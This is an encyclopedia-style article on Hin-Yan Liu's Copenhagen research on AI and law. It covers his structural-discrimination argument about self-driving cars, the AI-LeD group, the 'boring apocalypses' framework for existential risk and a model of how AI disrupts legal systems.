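# Hin-Yan Liu at Copenhagen: AI, Legal Disruption and Existential-Risk Governance

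## Hin-Yan Liu and the Copenhagen research group on AI and law

Hin-Yan Liu is an associate professor of law at the University of Copenhagen. He works on how to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and on what law and policy can do about global disasters. He also coordinates the faculty's Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group (AI-LeD). He and his colleagues produced two frameworks. "Governing Boring Apocalypses" describes how civilisation could fail through slow and mundane breakdowns, and the second framework is a model of how AI unsettles law. Liu also supervised the doctorate of Matthijs Maas, who became a researcher on global AI governance.

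Liu often writes about existential risk and global catastrophic risk together, so readers have to check which of them a given claim is about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale. A pandemic that killed hundreds of millions of people before societies recovered would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one.

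Legal disruption is change that unsettles the basic assumptions, principles or working of a legal system, rather than just posing a new case for existing rules. The abstract of Liu's 2022 University of Hong Kong talk, *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, gives the example of AI systems, which fall somewhere between agents and objects and so are hard to place in legal thinking that recognises only those two categories. Structural framing means looking for the source of harm in institutions, incentives and connected systems, not only in one machine, actor or event. Liu already took this approach before he wrote about AI.

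### From private military companies to AI

Liu took a first degree in psychology at the University of Alberta, then law degrees in London, and finished a doctorate at King's College London in 2012. His thesis was about private military companies, which sell armed security and other military services. Hart published the book version, *Law's Impunity*, in September 2015. Liu moved to Copenhagen the same year, after fellowships at the European University Institute in Florence, according to his University of Copenhagen profile.

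Liu argued that ordinary legal processes produce these companies' impunity, whereas the usual complaint was that the companies operate in a legal vacuum. Alain-Guy Sipowo (2015), in *Hin-Yan Liu, Law's Impunity*, a review for an international law journal, describes two ways this happens. Passive impunity arises when the law defines forbidden conduct so badly that the real conduct falls outside the definition. The main example is the narrow legal definition of a mercenary. Another is the crime of aggression, since the treaty behind the International Criminal Court covers individuals but not companies. Active impunity arises when a victim has a legal case but other legal rules defeat it, for example because a court lacks jurisdiction or the legal system does not recognise crimes by companies. Liu concluded that more law would not help until lawyers understood why the existing rules fail.

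Sipowo admired the book but found it paradoxical to show that the law cannot reach companies and then deny that new rules are necessary. Companies escape the criminal court because the drafters left them out, and only more drafting could change that. The book also gave little evidence of the problem's scale, citing three prominent cases, all involving American firms. Sipowo's most serious objection was that Liu treats law almost as if it had a will of its own and overlooks the states and businesses that shape it. Structural explanations generally run this risk, and blaming the system makes it hard to say who should fix it.

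Liu came to AI through autonomous weapons systems, which can select and attack targets without further human input. He sat on the steering group for a 2016 volume on these weapons and wrote a chapter on responsibility for what they do. As the technologies moved into civilian life, he developed a course called RoboLaw to cover their use there. An older University of Copenhagen biography, *Hin-Yan Liu*, says his varied topics share a concern for "subtle structural biases that look a lot like injustice" and that legal processes cannot detect. By May 2017, when he appeared on the Philosophical Disquisitions podcast episode *Liu on Responsibility and Discrimination in Autonomous Weapons and Self-Driving Cars* (2017), cars had also become one of his main subjects.

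### Self-driving cars and the power of AI

Autonomous vehicles are the clearest example of what Liu means by a structural bias. Philosophers and engineers were debating crash optimisation, or programming a car to do the least damage in an unavoidable crash. They had borrowed the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu (2018) objected that this framing hides what happens when every car is programmed with the same answer.

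One of his examples comes from the philosopher Patrick Lin. A car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. A rule that minimises harm picks the helmeted rider, who is more likely to survive. That choice is defensible in a single crash. Over a thousand such crashes, human drivers would react differently from one another and harm both kinds of rider, but a fleet following one rule would hit the helmeted rider every time. The people who took precautions would systematically carry the risk. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a manufacturer may copy the same code into every car, or learning algorithms with similar goals and surroundings may settle on the same behaviour without the cars communicating.

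Liu doubts that discrimination law would cover the pattern, because each decision has its own justification and an algorithm has no intent for a claimant to prove. He cites *Memphis v. Greene*, a 1981 case in which the US Supreme Court did not accept even a clearly unequal effect as proof of discriminatory intent. This part of the argument is strongest for American constitutional law. Many legal systems also prohibit indirect discrimination, where a neutral-looking rule burdens a protected group, and claimants there need not show intent. They would still face another difficulty Liu points out, which is that access to a self-driving car is hardly an innate characteristic of the kind the law protects. The same is true of wearing a helmet.

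Liu found a similar bias elsewhere in the debate. A carmaker profits from protecting its customers, whereas the person at the lever in the original trolley problem has nothing to gain. The question therefore shifts from which pedestrian to spare to which pedestrian the car could hit with the least harm to its passenger. Liu also expected cities to change their infrastructure to suit self-driving cars, reducing some people's access to public space. He imagined an "immunity device", a transmitter that makes cars swerve away from its owner. If many people carried one, the devices would need a ranking, and a car following it could in effect be targeting the lowest-ranked person within reach.

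John Danaher, the podcast's host, examined an earlier version of the argument in 2017 for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He agreed that shared software would make responses more uniform, even if rival manufacturers chose different rules. But the argument assumes that human drivers are now diverse enough to avoid a discriminatory pattern, and nobody can easily check that until self-driving cars dominate the roads. Danaher also suggested having cars switch at random between moral rules as a possible remedy. The effect may also be small, since Liu accepts that engineers expect unavoidable crashes to be rare and to become rarer. The mechanism matters more than this example because any widely copied decision rule could work in the same way.

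In *The Power Structure of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Liu moved from cars to AI as a whole. He argued that AI creates a new type of power relationship and weakens the procedures and institutions that people use to resist power. He distinguished three levels, loosely following the social theorist Steven Lukes. At the lowest level, AI displaces everyday decisions by individuals and groups. At the second, it affects the direction in which societies develop, and with it their rights and values. The highest level concerns existential threats to humanity. Liu argued that AI also weakens resistance because it tends to make people feel inferior.

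Liu concluded that regulating AI as such may be too specific a response, or may miss the point. If lawyers saw the core challenges as problems of power, they could connect responses that have so far diverged. This is attractive as a diagnosis but less so as guidance, because the displacement of an everyday decision and the extinction of humanity have little in common that a regulator could act on.

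### The AI-LeD research group

AI-LeD existed by the spring of 2018, when Liu signed the article on self-driving cars as the group's coordinator. No more precise founding date is on record. *Inaugural Workshop* (2018), an announcement in the university newspaper Uniavisen, invited people to register by 25 September for a free event with researchers from Copenhagen, Galway, Amsterdam and Graz. The workshop was intended to test the concept of legal disruption, look for its shortcomings and propose competing frameworks.

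The University of Copenhagen's Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption Research Group says on its web page that it aims to "define and refine" the legal, regulatory and governance questions that AI raises. Its members practise problem-finding, which means asking which questions a technology should raise before trying to solve those already recognised. They do not regard the technology itself as the thing to regulate.

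Their work has four strands. The first, on catastrophic and existential risk, starts from the familiar worry about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, and adds less direct routes to disaster. Total surveillance could let a totalitarian regime entrench itself. Undersea drones that can find missile submarines could undermine nuclear deterrence, which relies on the submarines staying hidden. The group sketches these mechanisms without estimating how likely they are. In the human rights strand, the group holds that existing law offers only an illusion of security against AI and that people need complementary protections. Members working on autonomous weapons expect military systems to spread into policing, and they have proposed replacing "autonomy" as the central concept with networks and systems. The last strand, on structural discrimination, continues Liu's work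 on cars.

The web page lists six students and eight researchers, three of whom are heads of research centres. The list is incomplete, since it omits Maas, whom the group's 2020 article *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* describes as a PhD fellow in AI-LeD. Liu's duties as coordinator must be inferred from what he did. He hosted the workshop, acted as the group's contact, organised a conference with Maas and Léonard Van Rompaey, and used the group's papers in his teaching. The group also held one-hour lunch meetings, each with one or two named members. Liu seems to have convened colleagues who had other jobs, and nothing suggests that the group was an institute with its own staff.

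It is unclear whether the group still meets. Its published programme of lunches runs from 16 September to 9 December but gives no year, and the accompanying text calls articles from 2020 "forthcoming". Liu's university profile still named him as coordinator in March 2026, but it also listed an autumn 2021 course as upcoming. Course descriptions are slightly better evidence. The University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2024) refers to current research in AI-LeD, while the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (2025) mentions only work at the Law Faculty. AI-LeD may by now be mainly a label for Liu's own research and teaching, though a changed course description is not enough to establish that.

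Two other bodies at the faculty have confusingly similar names. The Legal AI Lab coordinates research on AI and law more broadly. The University of Copenhagen's *About Legal AI Lab* lists work on AI tools for legal decisions among the lab's plans for 2026. The Copenhagen Legal Tech Lab has its own team, courses and *Newsletter* mailing list.

### Courses, students and a book

The record of the teaching is more continuous. According to the University of Copenhagen's *RoboLaw at UCPH*, RoboLaw covered topics from autonomous weapons and human rights to the governance of superintelligence. A master's course on AI and legal disruption was due to replace it in autumn 2018. The faculty still lists that course for 2026/27 in the University of Copenhagen's *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption*, with Liu as coordinator.

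The course selects its topics by their potential for legal disruption. It covers an AI application only if the application could displace legal presumptions or distort the regulatory system, and it drops an issue once the law has settled it. In 2024, students first considered whether AI needs a separate field of regulation. They then studied ways of analysing disruption, applied them to particular areas and ran their own seminars. The grade is based on a research paper on a question each student chooses.

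The law journal *Retskraft* published some of these papers in a special issue for the course in spring 2021. Liu lists the issue's five articles in *Experiments with research integration in teaching*. Robbe van Rossem's article is the closest to Liu's own work. It uses data that stand in for protected characteristics to examine the limits of discrimination law. Karen Richmond wrote about opaque methods of DNA analysis in criminal justice, Laure Helene Prevignano about the line between public and private law, Anna Kirby about diplomatic law, and Caroline Serbanescu about manipulation and democracy. Liu later recruited six former students to start the journal *Legal Disruption!*.

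He acknowledges that this proves little. He reports that 42% of the grades in a class of 22 were 12s, the top mark in Denmark, but says he has "no idea if what I am doing actually makes a difference", because the best students may choose the course. The *Retskraft* issue is stronger evidence, at least that students pursued the questions in their own research.

Around 2018, Liu was teaching "Law and Policy for Existential Risks" to bachelor's and master's students, according to an earlier University of Copenhagen profile. He then announced a course on the policy and governance of global catastrophic and existential risks for autumn 2021, in the political science department's programme on security risk management, but the announcement is not proof that the course ran. His doctoral courses, which train students in problem-finding, have covered disruption in legal research, models of legal disruption,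 and ignorance and uncertainty as starting points for a thesis.

Sue Anne Teo took that approach to human rights law in her doctoral thesis, *Towards human rights 2.0?*, which she defended on 12 December 2023. Uniavisen's notice of the defence, also titled *Towards human rights 2.0?* (2023), lists Liu as her supervisor. Most scholars in this area ask how AI affects particular rights, such as privacy or non-discrimination. Teo argued that this work is necessary but insufficient, because AI also undermines the foundations of those rights. Human rights law deals with individuals who have discrete claims, mostly against states, and many harms from AI do not fit that form. The rights also developed under social and material conditions that AI is changing. And AI challenges human dignity, their moral basis, by moving people out of the centre and disturbing the conditions in which they can act autonomously.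 Teo proposed rethinking dignity in terms of human vulnerability and taking seriously AI's affordances, the possibilities for action it offers.

As in Liu's car argument, the law's categories do not fit the harm. Teo has since presented the damage as gradual attrition in *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights* (2025). Her more recent research concerns chatbots that form emotional bonds with their users (Harvard Kennedy School, *Sue Anne Teo*).

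In 2023 Liu received DKK 846,891 for a monograph on AI and legal disruption. The Carlsberg Foundation's grant summary, *Why Regulate Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), begins with the complaint that, in the global race to regulate AI, people have lost sight of why it needs regulation. Liu planned to ask in the book what good worlds people could build with AI. Its publication remains unconfirmed. His March 2026 profile mentions *Law's Impunity* but not the new book, though parts of the profile are out of date, so the omission is only weak evidence that the book has not been published.

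## How ordinary weaknesses could lead to existential catastrophe

Liu developed his main framework on existential risk with Maas and Kristian Lauta, a Copenhagen scholar of disaster law. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2018), they objected that researchers mostly studied single events that could kill everyone, such as a supervolcano eruption, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI (one whose goals diverge from human interests). They thought humanity could reach the same end more slowly, through a series of failures, none of which would count as a global catastrophe on its own, and they called these outcomes "boring apocalypses".

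Liu, Lauta and Maas largely accept Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe, but they object that researchers had explored too narrow a range of routes to it. Bostrom classifies risks by how many people they affect and how badly, so two existential risks with entirely different causes get the same classification. In the 2024 anthology version of *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, they argue that blocking one route may barely change the overall risk if others stay open. They also worry that a government that pays for an easy fix, such as vaccine production or technical AI safety research, can treat the problem as solved and put off slower, costlier reforms.

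This is a complaint about emphasis, since the paper acknowledges earlier research on AI arms races, insurance against catastrophes and international diplomacy. Some scholars had also studied longer routes to extinction. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a 2013 framework by Tonn and Stiefel in which the world loses its oil, food and health systems collapse, then civilisation collapses, and finally the few survivors die.

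### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

To describe the neglected routes, Liu and colleagues borrowed a formula from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

A hazard is the external source of danger, such as a pathogen or an eruption. A vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes them more likely to fail under pressure. Exposure means the points where a hazard meets a vulnerability. For example, an earthquake becomes a risk only where people have put up buildings that could collapse (vulnerability) in an earthquake zone (exposure).

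The paper gives no numbers, so these figures are illustrative. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a dangerous new pathogen emerges this century (hazard), a 50% chance that it then spreads worldwide (exposure), and a 2% chance that a worldwide outbreak causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers (vulnerability). The existential risk is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. Safer laboratories that halved the hazard would cut this to 1 in 2,000. Halving the vulnerability, perhaps with food reserves and more robust hospitals, would reduce the risk by the same amount.

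Reducing vulnerability can do more than reducing a single hazard when several hazards act through the same weakness. Suppose a volcanic eruption also carries a 1-in-1,000 existential risk, and that in both cases the danger comes from failing food supplies. The combined risk is about 2 in 1,000. Halving the pathogen hazard lowers it to about 1.5 in 1,000, whereas halving the food system's vulnerability to both hazards lowers it to about 1 in 1,000. These figures don't account for cost, and making the world's food supply twice as robust may be much harder than making laboratories twice as safe.

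The formula stops being useful when a hazard is so large that no preparation could reduce the harm. One example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process that would alter the laws of physics and make human biochemistry impossible. Everyone would be exposed and nobody could survive, so exposure and vulnerability both equal 1, and the only way to lower the risk is to address the hazard itself. Liu and colleagues accept that a small group of extreme hazards is like this.

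The size of that group matters a great deal for AI. If a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre every human defence, as the researchers they criticise fear, it belongs in the same group as vacuum decay. Stronger institutions would then help mainly by stopping anyone from building it, or by making sure its builders had solved the technical problem of aligning it.

### Small shocks and fragile societies

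The framework's central claim is that an ordinary hazard could lead to an existential outcome if it met an existential vulnerability or an existential exposure. An existential hazard, one that could end humanity's future by itself, is therefore sufficient for such an outcome but not necessary. The framework still requires a trigger, because a weakness cannot turn into a disaster without some outside push, but the trigger can be minor or consist of many small events that go unnoticed.

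They draw their evidence from the history of civilisations, citing Jared Diamond and Niall Ferguson. Diamond recognised that collapse could be slow and emerge from complex interactions, while Ferguson compared a civilisation in crisis to a sandcastle that falls when someone adds a single grain. The two disagree about speed, but both could be right if weaknesses build up slowly and collapse then happens quickly.

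History is a weaker guide to whether such a collapse could be existential, because past collapses were limited in extent and humanity outlived all of them. Liu and colleagues respond that formerly isolated civilisations have now merged, so factors that once caused local collapses could combine into a global one. That makes a worldwide collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't explain why the survivors would never recover, and the collapse would not be existential if they did. Liu and colleagues say little about why recovery would fail, though their argument needs this step most.

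### Omission, negligence and intention

Liu and co-authors then classify vulnerabilities and exposures by how they arise. Three of the four vulnerability categories have counterparts in law. The exposure categories use "indirect" and "direct" in place of "passive" and "active".

| Category | Legal counterpart of the vulnerability | Example of vulnerability | Example of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
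| Ontological: it comes with being human and living on Earth | None | Constant need for food, water and air | Asteroids and supervolcanoes |
| Passive or indirect | Omission: a failure to act | No system to defend against asteroids | Unsustainable fishing |
| Active or direct | Negligence: action without proper care to prevent foreseeable harm | Centralised electricity grids that a solar flare could disable | Deforestation |
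| Intentional | Intention: action with a known purpose | Software flaws that intelligence services knowingly leave open | Nuclear weapons that states keep for deterrence |

Passive and active vulnerabilities can each be built, institutional or cultural. Built vulnerabilities lie in technology and infrastructure, such as the Spectre and Meltdown security flaws in widely used computer chips. Institutional vulnerabilities come from poor direction and coordination at the top, as when narrow bureaucratic interests block action on a known risk. Cultural vulnerabilities come from the public's habits and beliefs. People who distrust the authorities, for example, may ignore instructions during a disaster.

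The authors divide exposure into exposure of society and exposure of nature. They count overfishing because it damages an environment on which societies depend, even though it may do most people no immediate harm.

Liu and colleagues think that legislators can do nothing about ontological vulnerabilities, but that law becomes more useful further down the list, towards intentional ones. Its usefulness against intentional vulnerabilities is doubtful, because a government that wants a vulnerability will be hard to bind with a law against it. For example, nuclear forces on "launch on warning" can fire as soon as sensors report an incoming attack, so a false alarm could start a war. Liu and colleagues argue that governments accept some of this danger by design, and quote the theorist Kenneth Boulding's remark that if nuclear weapons had no chance of going off, "they would not deter anybody".

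People also choose exposure for more sympathetic reasons. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans and gave residents incentives to return, although it knew the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. Residents of Tehran, Kathmandu and San Francisco stay in known disaster zones because of history, identity or work. The authors do not criticise these residents, but conclude that societies often make decisions for reasons other than survival, at every level of government.

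The legal labels in the table can overlap. Omission is a kind of conduct and negligence is a standard of fault, so a person can be negligent by omission. Lawyers also usually treat an omission as a wrong only if someone had a duty to act, and it is unclear who had a duty to build an asteroid defence. Sundaram and Mani consider it almost impossible to say with certainty who bears responsibility for global catastrophic and existential risks. Sipowo objected that Liu's first book overlooked the states and businesses behind the law, and this objection partly applies here too, because the categories explain how a weakness came about but often leave out who should repair it.

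### AI surveillance as a test case

AI best illustrates what the framework adds. Most research on existential risk from AI focused on how to keep a superintelligence aligned with human values. Liu and colleagues regard that work as necessary but think much less capable systems could also contribute to an existential catastrophe. Their example is surveillance that combines automatic hacking, overhead sensing, data analysis and autonomous drones.

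Such surveillance could help authorities find someone who is engineering a pandemic before the pathogen gets out, which would reduce a hazard in the formula. But the same tools could help a totalitarian government identify whom to repress, and they could weaken nuclear deterrence by revealing hidden forces. AI-LeD also lists both dangers. A permanently entrenched regime could be an existential outcome even if humanity did not go extinct.

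An official who assessed only pandemic risk would approve the system. One who used the framework would also consider the state's vulnerability to tyranny and the stability of nuclear deterrence. The framework alone would not settle the decision, which depends on how likely each effect is, and the paper gives no estimates. It would still help the official find safeguards, such as limits on who can use the data or an agreement not to track missile submarines.

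In another of their examples, unemployment from automation, frequent cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda could make the public anxious about technology and distrustful of regulators. Governments might respond with rushed and counterproductive rules, or find it harder to cooperate with one another. Humanity would then be less able to deal with AI, climate change or synthetic biology. This is perhaps the purest case of a boring apocalypse, since it involves no catastrophic event, but it depends on many uncertain steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

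### Problems with the framework

The factors have no units, and the authors do not explain how to measure them. They concede in a note that the formula is "not a mathematically valid equation" and only expresses how several variables relate. That is a reasonable defence of the formula as a checklist, but it also means nobody can use the formula to confirm the authors' suggestion that boring apocalypses may be more likely than spectacular ones.

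Multiplication also fits their theory poorly. The numerical example above treated each factor as independent, but the theory is mainly about cases where the factors change one another. A pandemic could weaken governments, and weaker governments could let the next outbreak spread further. A simple product leaves out this feedback, as well as tipping points like the one in Ferguson's sandcastle, where a tiny increase in pressure has an enormous effect.

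The categories also overlap. The authors list centralised electricity grids as a vulnerability, but elsewhere suggest that global infrastructure such as energy markets and the internet may be better classed as exposure. AI is even harder to place. In the table of vulnerabilities, misaligned AI is classed as intentional, although developers normally try to avoid misalignment. In the table of exposures, AI is classed as indirect, a by-product of arrangements made for other purposes. The authors also describe AI as a technology that creates existential hazards, so it falls under all three parts of the formula.

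One could defend this by saying that AI plays different roles in different scenarios, as it does in the surveillance example. In that case, the tables should classify scenarios rather than technologies. Two researchers who applied the current tables to AI could easily reach different results.

The framework can also make almost any social problem a matter of human survival. Its examples include urbanisation, inequality, intensive farming and global diets. If all of these contribute to existential risk, a government with a limited budget needs some way to rank them, and the framework doesn't provide one.

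Liu and colleagues see the breadth partly as an advantage. If small problems can cascade into existential ones, ordinary improvements in government may help protect against existential catastrophe, and they would benefit people even if no catastrophe came. Liu and colleagues also distinguish mitigation, which tries to prevent a hazard, from adaptation, which makes societies better able to withstand it, and note that governments can pursue both at once. Their view that vulnerabilities get too little attention has some support. Sundaram and Mani, citing a 2020 survey of global governance by Kemp and Rhodes, conclude that the arrangements for drivers and vulnerabilities are even less clear than the already messy ones for particular hazards. This is a good reason to study vulnerabilities more, but it does not show which to fix first.

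The authors admit several limits. Attempts to reduce one vulnerability may create another, which they compare to an illness caused by medical treatment. In an example from their table, a project to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere could backfire badly if it were interrupted. Responses that rely on law and government are also subject to the familiar failings of both. The framework also makes an already difficult field more complicated, and the authors leave open whether the benefits justify this.

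### The Covid-19 follow-up

In *Apocalypse Now?* (December 2020), Liu, Lauta and Maas used the Covid-19 pandemic to "test and refine" their account of how hazards, vulnerabilities and exposures interact to cause a disaster or make it worse. They also considered why international law and institutions had fallen short, what this showed about how they would cope with an existential risk, and where research and governance might go next.

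Covid-19 suits this purpose because the harm depended on far more than the virus. However, *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) puts the death toll at 6 to 20 million people, or around 0.1% of the world's population. Many researchers use a loss of 10% as a rough threshold for a global catastrophe. The pandemic could therefore test whether weak institutions make a disaster worse, but not whether the process can continue all the way to an existential outcome.

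### Who has used the framework

The paper began as a presentation at the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk in 2016, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge organised. It then appeared in a special issue of the journal *Futures* based on the conference. When SJ Beard and Tom Hobson reprinted it in *An Anthology of Global Risk* in 2024, they called its approach "now widely adopted" and cited chapters 12 and 20 of the book as examples. Because the anthology presents work linked to CSER, these examples are better evidence of uptake around the centre than in the wider field.

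Citation numbers are more modest. The University of Copenhagen's research page for Liu, Lauta and Maas's *Governing Boring Apocalypses* shows 16 citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications, but does not date the count. For comparison, Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents when they searched Scopus for "existential risk" up to 2024. They also point out that such databases miss the reports, online posts and shared documents that make up much of the field's output. The figure of 16 may be old and incomplete, but by itself it does not support calling the paper "widely adopted".

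The clearest case of other researchers using the boring-apocalypses paper is a 2021 study of volcanoes by Lara Mani and colleagues. They looked for places where important systems, such as shipping lanes and submarine cables, run close together near volcanoes. An eruption at one of these "pinch points" could have global effects without being a super-eruption. This closely matches the paper's argument that a moderate hazard does extraordinary damage because of where people have concentrated their infrastructure. Sundaram and Mani state that the study took its idea of "existential vulnerabilities" from Liu, Lauta and Maas.

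They also call the framing influential among "numerous authors" and name a 2022 article on extreme climate change by Luke Kemp and colleagues as another example. Mani can reliably say what influenced her own study, but she is a less independent judge of the wider field, since she and her co-author both work at CSER and thank Maas for his help with the review. Their summary of the formula also omits exposure, leaving only hazard and vulnerability. At least in this account, the general idea of existential vulnerability has been taken up more than the detailed classification.

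Other researchers proposed similar ideas. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues suggested classifying global catastrophic risks by which critical system fails, how the harm spreads and why prevention does not work. For an asteroid, these might be the food supply, a dust cloud and the lack of any means to deflect it. A 2025 framework by Arnscheidt and colleagues also combines hazards with vulnerabilities, but Sundaram and Mani trace it to research on complex adaptive systems, not to Liu and his co-authors.

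There is less evidence from disaster policy. Stauffer and colleagues surveyed experts about 302 hazards for a 2023 report for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council. They picked out ten that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure disruption. They treated climate change and AI separately, as processes that can amplify many other dangers. Like Liu, Lauta and Maas, they wanted researchers to pay more attention to how a disaster develops, and they organised their analysis around hazard, exposure and vulnerability.

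The shared vocabulary does not show that Stauffer and colleagues took it from the boring-apocalypses paper. Disaster researchers used these three terms long before that paper appeared in 2018, as Liu, Lauta and Maas acknowledge, and Stauffer and colleagues cite UN terminology for their definitions. Their idea of exposure is also narrower, covering people and assets in hazard-prone areas. They cite the Covid-19 follow-up as a source on pandemics, but do not cite the 2018 paper.

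The framework may still have influenced the UN report indirectly. Mani co-wrote the report, and it cites her earlier volcano study, which used the concept of existential vulnerabilities. The UN office and the science council also commissioned the review by Sundaram and Mani to inform the report, although the published version came out two years later. These connections make it plausible that the people who wrote the report knew the framework, but the only documented link is the citation on pandemics.

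## The Copenhagen model of how AI disrupts law

Liu's second framework is about the legal system itself. He and Maas developed it with John Danaher, who had earlier examined Liu's argument about cars, and with Luisa Scarcella, Michaela Lexer and Léonard Van Rompaey. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Disruption* (Liu et al., 2020) describes how a new technology comes to disrupt a legal system and what can then happen to the law. Liu and his co-authors designed the model for AI but expect it to work for other technologies with minor changes.

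### The case against regulating one application at a time

Liu and colleagues compare much AI regulation to whack-a-mole because lawmakers respond to each problem as it appears. Lawyers debating autonomous weapons, for example, treat liability and cascading accidents as questions for the law of war, although self-driving cars raise much the same ones.

Their main example is deepfakes, realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI, which emerged in 2017. In the summer of 2019 Virginia banned deepfake pornography made without consent, and California and China introduced bans that autumn, with California's aimed at elections. Critics complained of loopholes, but Liu and colleagues blame the narrow approach itself. Lawmakers concentrated on fake video, though propagandists might find fake text more useful, and overlooked "cheap fakes", which need only ordinary editing. A narrow view of the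 problem also encourages technical fixes that soon fail. Early detectors, for example, looked for faces that did not blink, and forgers corrected the flaw within months.

The authors think this happens throughout AI regulation. Hype and shocking incidents attract attention that should go to the most serious problems, and indirect effects get put off. A law that removes the latest symptom can also make people think they have solved the problem, even though the technology and its uses keep changing.

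This is a good argument for sharing lessons between fields, but a weaker one for the consistent rules across cars, weapons and trading software that the authors also want. A trading error and an unlawful killing may both raise questions about who controlled the machine but still need very different rules. Maas has since acknowledged part of this difficulty. In *The technology triad*, Hopster and Maas (2023) call AI too amorphous to regulate easily as one technology and see some value in rules for particular applications.

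### Essential qualities or salience

Lawyers had already debated a similar question about the internet. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, said in 1996 that a separate field of cyberlaw made no more sense than a "law of the horse", since general rules could deal with both. Lawrence Lessig replied that lawyers could learn about the limits of law by studying cyberspace, because law is only one of four things that regulate behaviour, along with social norms, markets and architecture, meaning physical or software design that makes some actions easy and others impossible.

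Ryan Calo later argued that three essential qualities make robots legally distinctive: embodiment (they act physically), emergence (they behave in ways their programmers did not foresee) and social valence (people respond to them as something between an object and an agent). Jack Balkin objected that a technology's apparent essence changes, so lawyers should ask what its use makes salient. In 1991 the internet seemed to be about cheap and anonymous communication. By 1999 lawyers were more concerned with filtering and surveillance, and by 2008 with how easily people could organise online.

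Liu and colleagues mostly side with Balkin, but they think he underestimated how often technology creates new problems as well as revealing old ones. They also point out that he offered no way to rank the problems that become salient. Their own solution is to set a high threshold by limiting the model to uses of AI that unsettle the foundations of the legal system. This excludes routine questions but doesn't rank the problems that meet the threshold.

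### How a disruptive moment comes about

The model's first stage is based on affordances, or possibilities for action. The psychologist James Gibson, who introduced the idea, held that an affordance exists whether or not anyone notices it. The designer Don Norman held that an affordance is of little use if nobody perceives it, so a product also needs signifiers, cues that show people what they can do with it. Liu and colleagues are most interested in uses that no designer signalled, because people may discover them suddenly.

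In the Copenhagen model, three barriers can stop people from acting on an affordance, a scheme adapted from the psychologist Vlad Glăveanu. An affordance is *uninvented* if the technology does not exist, *unperceived* if the technology exists but nobody has realised what it makes possible, and *unexploited* if people know what they could do but norms hold them back. Inventing the technology removes the first barrier, recognising what it makes possible removes the second, and acting despite the norms removes the third.

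Each of these changes can cause a disruptive moment, when people in a legal system see that new behaviour has created a problem existing law does not handle. The behaviour can still be hypothetical. Lawyers began to argue about responsibility for autonomous weapons once they realised that armies could use them, and actual use in battle may raise different problems. In 2019, two writers proposed connecting AI to the command of US nuclear forces. The idea had passed the first two barriers but not the third, because it faced serious objections. If a government overrode those objections, it could cause a new legal disruption without any new invention.

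This is why disruptive moments from one invention can come years apart and look unrelated. Legislators can try to act before they happen, as states did when they banned exploding bullets and blinding lasers. But lawyers in the 1960s proposed a treaty on the centre of the Earth, and in the 1970s others wanted to regulate weather control. Liu and colleagues add that a treaty written around a fixed list of foreseen problems can leave the law less able to adapt to problems that aren't on the list.

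In the Copenhagen model, disruption is intrinsic when it begins inside the legal system. Police might adopt facial recognition to enforce existing criminal law, for example, and the surveillance might then change how people behave and undermine other legal norms. Extrinsic disruption begins outside the legal system. The highway code has to change because of self-driving cars, for example, even though companies do not build them mainly to improve compliance with it.

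### What can happen to the law

In the second stage, the law can go through development, displacement or destruction, categories that Maas introduced in a 2019 article. Development adapts the law from within. Displacement means that officials use technology to get results they previously got through ordinary legal processes. Destruction is a sustained failure to regulate. The examples below come from the 2020 article, except for the speed-limited car.

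| Response | Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | New gap | No existing rule covers the behaviour | AI that can track nuclear submarines may require a new treaty |
| Development | Uncertainty | Lawyers cannot tell which rule applies | AI falls between agent and object, which confuses liability |
| Development | Wrong scope | A rule covers too much or too little | A loophole in US company law might let an AI system control a company |
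| Development | Obsolescence | A rule loses its object or justification, or costs too much to enforce | A right to work loses its basis if automation removes most jobs |
| Displacement | Automation | Machines apply or enforce existing rules | Cameras identify speeding drivers and software punishes them |
| Displacement | Replacement | Design steers behaviour without a rule | A car physically cannot exceed the speed limit |
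| Destruction | Erosion | Lawmakers see a problem but cannot regulate it effectively | States have no global treaty on cyberwarfare |
| Destruction | Decline | People become better able to evade or defy law in general | Printed patterns fool automated surveillance cameras |

The two forms of displacement affect people differently. A driver caught by a camera has broken a rule and can dispute the fine, but the driver of a speed-limited car has no rule to break or contest, even when rushing someone to hospital. According to the abstract of Liu's 2022 Hong Kong talk, these other ways of regulating can circumvent legal safeguards. Automated enforcement also carries a risk, because legislators may have drafted a law assuming that the police would sometimes be lenient.

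Erosion can happen gradually. In one of the article's scenarios, a government bans a technology after a public outcry, finds that people ignore the ban, replaces it with restrictions and then weakens those until the law only endorses what people already do. It seems odd to count this as destruction, because a legislature that relaxes an unpopular and unworkable ban may be doing its job. Liu and colleagues compare the scenario to Prohibition in the United States, whose repeal few people would call a failure of law. Decline is more speculative, as they acknowledge, because new technologies often seem to increase the power of states more than the power of people who resist them.

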